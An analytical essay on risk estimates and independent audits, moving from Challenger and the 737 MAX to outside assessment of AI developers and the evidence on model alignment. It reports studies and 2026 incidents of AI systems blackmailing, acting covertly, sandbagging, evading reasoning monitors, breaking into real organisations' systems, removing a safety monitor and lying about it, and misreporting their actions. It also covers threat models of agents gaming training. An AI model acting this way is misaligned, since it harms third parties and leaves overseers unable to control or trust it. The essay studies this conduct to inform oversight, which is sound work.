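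The shuttle's record was too short to settle the matter. Before Challenger was lost, 24 missions had returned safely, but there was a 79 per cent chance of that even if the engineers were right. NASA had a much longer record for solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that a mature design might fail once in 50 flights and that great care might bring this below one in 100. NASA officials set the rocket record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. With people on board, they wrote, the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

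NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two of them. The chance of two or more losses would be about one in a million at the managers' rate and about 39 per cent at the engineers' rate. Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA recalculated the risks of those flights using lessons from 30 years of flying. collectSPACE gives the results as one in nine for each of the first nine missions and one in ten for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger.

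NASA had also been relaxing its acceptance criteria. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, which has no safety factor even if it is still standing.

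The rule for engine parts originally required two samples to run without failure for twice the approved time. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the approved time at 1,375 seconds instead of the half that the rule implied. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure, not a cracked one, so under the new definition no engine had failed.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is closer to the second explanation. She found "an incremental descent into poor judgment" rather than misconduct. Each time the O-rings suffered more damage than expected and the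 crew returned safely, engineers and managers analysed the damage and accepted a little more of it. She called this the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that nobody was "playing 'Russian roulette'", a comparison Feynman had used.

If Vaughan is right, removing the managers' financial motive would not have been enough, because the engineers had accepted the damaged joints too. Some engineers warned about the cold on the eve of the launch, but they lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A safety rule should have required the managers to show that flying was safe.

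Feynman praised another part of NASA for how it checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and treated any error it found as serious. Both groups served the same programme, so internal assessors can be effective if their job is to find faults and nobody holds it against them when they do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing rated a hazard on the 737 MAX too low, and most of the people who might have corrected the rating worked for Boeing. The aircraft's larger engines could push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a function that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

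Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

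Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic, according to the US House transport committee's final report (2020). Boeing later let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, up from 0.6. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the tail moved, but not when a sensor failed, which also sets off several confusing alarms.

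The FAA relied on Boeing employees, acting on its behalf, to approve much of the 737 MAX's design. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to them, according to the US transport department's inspector general. This saved the FAA from hiring experts in every system, but Boeing still paid these employees. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of those who answered reported possible undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

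A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing another 157 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly.

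In December 2020 Congress tightened the system but kept delegation. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and bans companies from interfering with them. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates the approval of a critical system. But when the law's deadline for modern cockpit alerts arrived two years later, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

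In February 2024, an expert panel set up by law found that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against employees who act on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still influence their salaries and their chances of being laid off. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it gave back part of this work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025.

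### Reasons never to call a risk solved

Boeing gained from approval, but people can also gain from a risk that persists. A charity that fights a disease, or a research field that studies a danger, loses donations and jobs if everyone agrees that the problem is over, so its members have a reason to keep finding danger.

The sociologist David Sills studied an organisation in this position, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, in *The Volunteers* (1957). President Franklin Roosevelt had founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers collected donations across the United States. The Foundation paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine and for the large trial that tested it. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan evaluated the trial independently, though with the Foundation's money, and announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked.

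Sills asked what would become of the Foundation once polio was under control. He found that many volunteers valued the Foundation for more than its original purpose, and he expected it to adopt a new one, a process he called the succession of goals. In 1958 the Foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it still exists as the March of Dimes.

The Foundation therefore kept going without pretending that polio was unsolved. Pretending would have been hard, because American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 ten years later. A field that studies a rare catastrophe has no such figures to check its claims against, so the polio case gives only limited reassurance. The smallpox campaign also declared success, which put its own staff out of work, but its waiting period was set in advance and outside commissions judged the evidence.

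Tracking the same researchers before and after they leave a safety field could show whether their jobs influence their estimates of the risk. If their estimates consistently fell after they left, though they had learned nothing new about the risk, their jobs had probably influenced them. The Gujarat study similarly compared the same auditors under two systems of pay. Showing that the field's members worry more than other people would not be enough, because worried people are more likely to join it.

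Another sign of bias would be if a field got the evidence it had said would satisfy it and then asked for something else. NASA did the opposite with its rule for turbine blades, relaxing it whenever the engines failed to meet it. A stricter rule isn't always a sign of bias, since a new technology may bring new dangers, but the field should be able to name the danger that made the old rule inadequate.

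A field can also broaden its definition of the problem without a financial motive. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. A similar shift occurred when people judged threatening faces and unethical research proposals. A safety field could guard against this by having its members judge some old cases again, without telling them which ones were old.

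A recent statement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows why such checks are needed. Reporting on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The worry is reasonable, since some models had already tried to hide evidence. But if both good and bad results always raised concern, no result could lower it. METR avoids this problem by saying that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help settle the question. Once it has that access, its impartiality can be judged by whether good results reassure it.

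### Outside checks on AI developers

No American law requires AI developers to give outside assessors this access. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. According to the National Law Review, the accord does not set standards for auditors' qualifications or independence, or require anyone to publish an audit. The companies can choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

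The table gives the terms of OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors, combining details from thezvi, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models might secretly work against OpenAI | Selected models and training data, and pre-approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
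| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety-case documents, and pre-approved staff | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
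| Goodfire | Helps to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

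In September Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

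OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessors, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The agreements also go further than earlier arrangements. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another group investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than their own. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported this and criticises the new terms too.

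Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. Accenture's embedded assessors are to have employee-like access, which is more than OpenAI has given. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and neither firm's press release addressed the conflict of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. NPR does not report the fee or the terms for publishing findings. Accenture depends less on one AI developer than a small nonprofit would, but it could lose its promotional work for Anthropic if it wrote a harsh report.

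Payment is the least clear part of OpenAI's agreements. Its 2025 terms for outside assessors allowed it to fund them or subsidise their computing, and to review their findings before publication, according to Stan Ventures. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free access to their models. It acknowledges that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi, but Goodfire turned it down.

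Even an assessor who takes no money from the developer depends on it for time with the model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, five working days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, although a voluntary standard for such tests says that at least 20 working days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside assessments.

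Random assignment would reduce that power, but it needs enough qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, and many of their experts have worked with the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to understand a client. These would suit AI developers better than a new assessor every few weeks.

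### Licensed auditors and findings without consequences

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute to develop standards for outside audits. It has proposed four AI Assurance Levels, from Level 1, which is roughly today's practice of limited testing and restricted access, to Level 4, which would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries. Auditors would need deep access to non-public information. AVERI does not want to rely on developers' goodwill to pay for the audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Brundage thinks insurers and large customers could demand them. AVERI's own donors include an AI insurance company and employees of AI developers, so it has some ties to the industry.

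Fathom, a nonprofit, wants the government to set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers who volunteered for verification would gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that these organisations would separate technical facts from political choices. The proposal relies on competition between them to improve the testing.

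The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks independent AI auditors would compete to be quick, cheap and undemanding. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid government-recognised agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency would not give the top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that supports him. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

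Scholl accepts that assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one, but he says it would also remove the competition that Fathom relies on. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep some competition, because the bonus made randomly assigned auditors compete on accuracy instead of for clients. Licensed AI auditors could do the same for claims that a second team can check, such as how often a monitoring system catches planted misbehaviour. This would not work for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody could tell which auditors had earned the bonus.

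An honest audit may also fail to change what a company does. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that the industry may capture its auditors, and that proposals aimed at catastrophes can miss harms to civil rights. The Gujarat results support her main point, because more accurate audits had little effect on plants that were only slightly over the limit and had little punishment to fear.

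OpenAI can cite one internal body whose findings have had consequences, its safety and security committee. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Under the White House accord, a board committee would have a similar duty to see that problems are fixed, but it would face no legal penalty if it failed.

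Congress may go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would place outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. OpenAI supports it. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed open questions for the next Congress, including who would license the auditors, who would pay them and whether a developer would have to fix a model that failed. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

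## Evidence that an AI model is aligned

An auditor with access to an AI company would first need to know which claim to check. A company that releases a model claims that this version, with its safeguards and in its permitted uses, is unlikely to pursue something its developers and users don't want. The claim that alignment is solved is much broader, because it covers models that nobody has built yet.

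The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, sets four conditions for a solution: people have built superintelligent AI agents; they can safely get those agents to use their main abilities; they have access to the main benefits, such as cures for diseases; and they have not lost control. Superintelligent agents are far better than any human expert at almost every mental task. Losing control, in Carlsmith's sense, means that AI systems seize power nobody intended them to have and become the dominant actors on the planet.

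He has other names for other ways of escaping disaster. People who never build such agents have *avoided* the problem, as everyone has so far, while people who build them but can trust them only with tasks like mathematics in a sealed environment have *handled* it.

Carlsmith's definition of "solved" is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't require people to stay in control forever, or even for the next few decades. One company could meet all four conditions while a competitor's rogue system was about to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts this because he mainly wants safe superintelligent help with whatever problems come next. People could therefore solve alignment in his sense and still have only a managed risk.

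Nobody can yet show that the four conditions hold, because they concern agents that don't exist. Today's evidence is directly relevant only to the narrower claim about a particular model.

### Tests of behaviour

The most direct test puts a model in a situation where misbehaving would serve its goals and counts how often it misbehaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs.

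The researchers also ran a version that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. A tester who ran the scenario 20 times would almost certainly see blackmail at the higher rate, but would miss it about a quarter of the time at the lower rate. The comparison isn't controlled, because the model reached its own conclusion in each run and the runs may have differed in other ways.

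Developers can train such behaviour away, but this makes it harder to know what the test measures. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant facts. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

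The trained models also remarked more often that someone was testing them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, and more common when the changes made them less aware. So part of the thirtyfold improvement in o3 came from its getting better at spotting tests, and the experiment doesn't show how large that part was.

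### Audits of models with a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well an audit detects flaws by planting one in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the automatic grader used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

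Three successes out of four suggest a power of 75 per cent, but with so few teams the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent. Bricken, Wang and colleagues got more data by having AI agents repeat the exercise (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it 42 per cent of the time.

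The table shows how much a clean audit at each power would lower the estimated chance of a flaw like the planted one, from a prior estimate of 10 per cent.

| Auditor | Power | Chance of a flaw after the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | 13% | 8.8% |
| Many AI agents, pooled | 42% | 6.1% |
| Human teams | About 75% | 2.7% |

These figures apply to one kind of flaw, and other kinds may be much harder to find. Another flaw is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues describe a contest held by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which. Training the models further on a correct example brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement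 didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

### Reading a model's internal states

If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its internal activity might still reveal this. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 model that separates honest from deceptive statements. They used simple examples to find the pattern, then tested the resulting detector on harder ones, including a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading. When set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the detector caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

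That is the highest power in any of these studies, but the detector would be less useful for monitoring a model in everyday use. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones. The detector would catch about 97 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in a hundred would be real. The researchers judged its performance insufficient as a robust defence.

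Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, still puts much of his hope in reading models' internal states. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that a more capable model can pretend better during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not *thinking* about pretending. Tests of behaviour should therefore become less reliable as models improve, but there is no equally basic reason to expect the same of reading their internal states.

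An easier method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, known as the chain of thought. An OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores how well this works by multiplying the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but scores zero, because it clears no good behaviour. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor.

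### Estimating rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before release and receive billions afterwards. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without a bad answer rule out only rates above one in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small sample by using the probability that a language model assigns to each answer it might write. A researcher can find that a request has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular harmful answer without waiting for that answer to appear.

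The method measures how likely the most dangerous request in a sample is to produce the harmful answer, and how that chance rises as the sample grows. Suppose the chance is one in a billion (10^−9) for the worst of 100 requests, one in a million (10^−6) for the worst of 1,000, and one in 10,000 (10^−4) for the worst of 10,000. Each exponent is two-thirds of the one before. If the pattern continues, the chance would be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 100,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of a million. The harmful answer would then probably appear in use, even though the developer never saw it in testing.

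Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on counting failures, but like the Good-Turing estimate, it requires the requests in use to come from the same source as those in the sample. The researcher also has to specify which behaviour to look for. And if a model behaves differently when the stakes appear real, the forecast describes only its behaviour in tests.

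### Developers' verdicts and the incidents of 2026

In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic uses a phrase to sum up evidence of these kinds and rate the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. The summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released in June 2026, first called that risk "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this clerical error to "very low" to match the body of the card. Because neither phrase is a number, it's hard to say how large the error was.

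Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argued largely by comparison. It said Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk had been judged very low, and had no new worrying traits. The full verdict, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". A comparison like this is only as good as the earlier verdict, and risk could rise slightly with each model without any of them looking much worse than its predecessor.

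Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more detailed argument. It had three parts: experience with earlier models and what the training rewarded, the results of the alignment tests, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. The last part relied partly on the model being unreliable at complex tasks. Anthropic was working to fix that weakness, so this part of the argument would eventually stop holding.

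Six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In its next assessment, in September, Anthropic rated the risk from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low", citing incidents of this kind. Anthropic deserves credit for revising the rating publicly, but the evidence that led to the revision came from accidents, some of which happened before it rated Opus 5, rather than from the tests it had designed to measure alignment.

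OpenAI had more incidents. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and also into Australia's public health insurance system and a German programming forum, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports. They also targeted two US government websites and, in more than 50 cases, posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Those 700 can't count as 700 independent failures, because copies of one model share its faults. Separately written programs also share some faults, because their programmers make some of the same mistakes, but copies of a model share far more.

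In OpenAI's own tests, its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But Astra could also evade the monitors that read its reasoning, at least when testers told it to, which made one way of checking that improvement less reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite result on a narrower question. It tested whether models in a simulation would attack other organisations' software without being asked to. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's filters for such behaviour switched off. Both findings can be true because the tests covered different situations, but someone who had seen only one would have predicted the other wrongly.

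On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes misreported its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" about hard tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and restraint.

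This is good evidence that behavioural tests can detect some faults, and that a company will sometimes act on them at a cost. It's weaker evidence about the models that pass. OpenAI plans to retrain the same base model with rewards for the correct behaviour. If the next version does well on the same tests, it may have become more honest or only better at those tests. GPT-6 Astra kept misbehaving after it passed. In October OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

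### Whether older methods carry over

Aviation learned from its accidents partly because aircraft designs change slowly. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to replace GPT-6 Astra about a month after launching it, and the replacement was worse in two respects that matter for safety. One model's safety record may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the next model will be.

The reply is that successive models have a lot in common. Developers train them on similar text by similar methods, and much of what developers learn from one model applies to the next. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to some support for this in figures that OpenAI published in November. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differed little in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. But the reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because GPT-6.2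 is a large step beyond GPT-5.2 and most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, where bad habits can also arise.

Another difference is that an AI model, unlike a reactor valve, can often detect when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model could identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

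Older industries have had this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly test models on records of real work, which are harder for the models to distinguish from real use. They can also weaken a model's internal representations of being tested. When Anthropic's researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more in some tests, which gave them an idea of how much misbehaviour the tests had missed because the model recognised them. These remedies work for now, but AI models, unlike Volkswagen's software, are becoming more capable. Hubinger expects them eventually to detect even tests based on real work, because the records come from the past and the world keeps changing.

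Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. Many of the summer's break-ins took place during tests or training. A model may attack a real target because it thinks the target is part of the exercise.

The most serious difference is that a failure could be impossible to repair. Investigators can study a crashed airliner and fix the rest of the fleet, but nobody could correct a superintelligent system that had already taken control. When physicists considered whether particle colliders could cause an irreparable disaster, they could point out that cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times without one, but superintelligent AI has no such natural precedent.

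Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, answers that nobody has to get alignment right the first time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives his reasons. He argues that a new model won't gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because it needs enormous amounts of capital, improves fairly slowly during training, and follows other models that are nearly as good. Developers can therefore survive many failures and learn from them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with the models.

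OpenAI's incidents offer a small test of this. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not trace the attack of 11 to 13 July to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The second incident was much less serious, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI had learned something.

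Correction of this kind requires someone to notice the failure. Hubinger argues that people can still review what today's models do and tell whether it's bad. If a model does things too complicated for its overseers to follow, they lose the ground truth they need to learn from mistakes. A model that improves gradually will still pass that point, and developers may not notice when it does. They may also have less time than the argument assumes. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities could then outpace monitoring.

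### What researchers conclude

Garriga-Alonso thinks that current methods will be enough. Besides the argument about gradual progress, he points out that models learn human values from human writing. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand those values. He left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His decision carries some weight because people who study a danger have a reason to keep finding it.

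David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Current models are more aligned than he had expected, and he thinks weaker, trusted models can help oversee stronger ones.

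Leike thinks the problem is solvable but not yet solved. He says that models aren't really superhuman yet, so researchers are still working "on easy mode", and that they will succeed only if they keep doing the work.

Hubinger agrees that most current models are quite well aligned. In early 2024 he thought there was a 5 to 10 per cent chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and he has since lowered this to between 1 and 5 per cent. But he had always worried more about a danger that developers have hardly met, and in early 2024 he put its chance at 20 to 25 per cent. Companies will want models that can pursue a goal in the world for months, for example by running a business. Training for such tasks rewards gathering money and influence, and tends to produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason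 to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals, and training that rewards only results could not then correct them.

Hubinger and the optimists disagree about how much today's good results count. If Hubinger is right, current models would look well behaved whether aligning superhuman ones will be easy or very hard, because people can still find the faults in current models and train them out. So their good behavior shouldn't make anyone favor one view over the other. The optimists can reply that someone who thought in 2015 that alignment was nearly impossible would hardly have predicted models that understand human values as well as today's do. That is a fair point, but Hubinger's agent would also understand human values well.

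Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who doubts that companies will make strong safety cases, says that basic methods of using AI to oversee AI have worked better than he expected, but he expects much of this to break down once models far exceed human ability. He has written that the world could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, given the political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. That is close to Dalrymple's figure, but the two disagree widely, because Dalrymple assumed no further progress on alignment while Greenblatt assumed a great effort.

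Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and long-standing critic of how companies build AI, considers how low a risk society should demand. He believes safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from reactors or asteroids. The arithmetic supports this claim, at least for asteroids. The chance of a catastrophic impact is about one in a billion a year, or about 5 in 100 million over 50 years. Dalrymple's lower figure, 5 per cent, is a million times higher.

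All of these views predate the incidents of summer 2026. Hubinger published his essay a few months before the others gave their views, or had them reported, around the start of that year. The incidents count against anyone who thought that current methods already keep models within bounds. They count less against the argument from gradual progress, which predicts failures that people survive and correct. The incidents also didn't test Hubinger's main fear, since people could see what the agents had done.

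### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

After the incidents, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In a proposal published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold and for limits, which can change over time, on how far AI surpasses people. OpenAI argues that the limits are needed even if alignment succeeds, because people might be unable to control a perfectly aligned system they couldn't understand.

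For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models. Pachocki has given three reasons why this is getting harder, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing what its models write in their private reasoning, so that the models have no direct reason to hide anything there, but that reasoning now mixes with messages that OpenAI has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at thinking without writing anything down.

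The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores eight days before the proposal. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at about 0.76 a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

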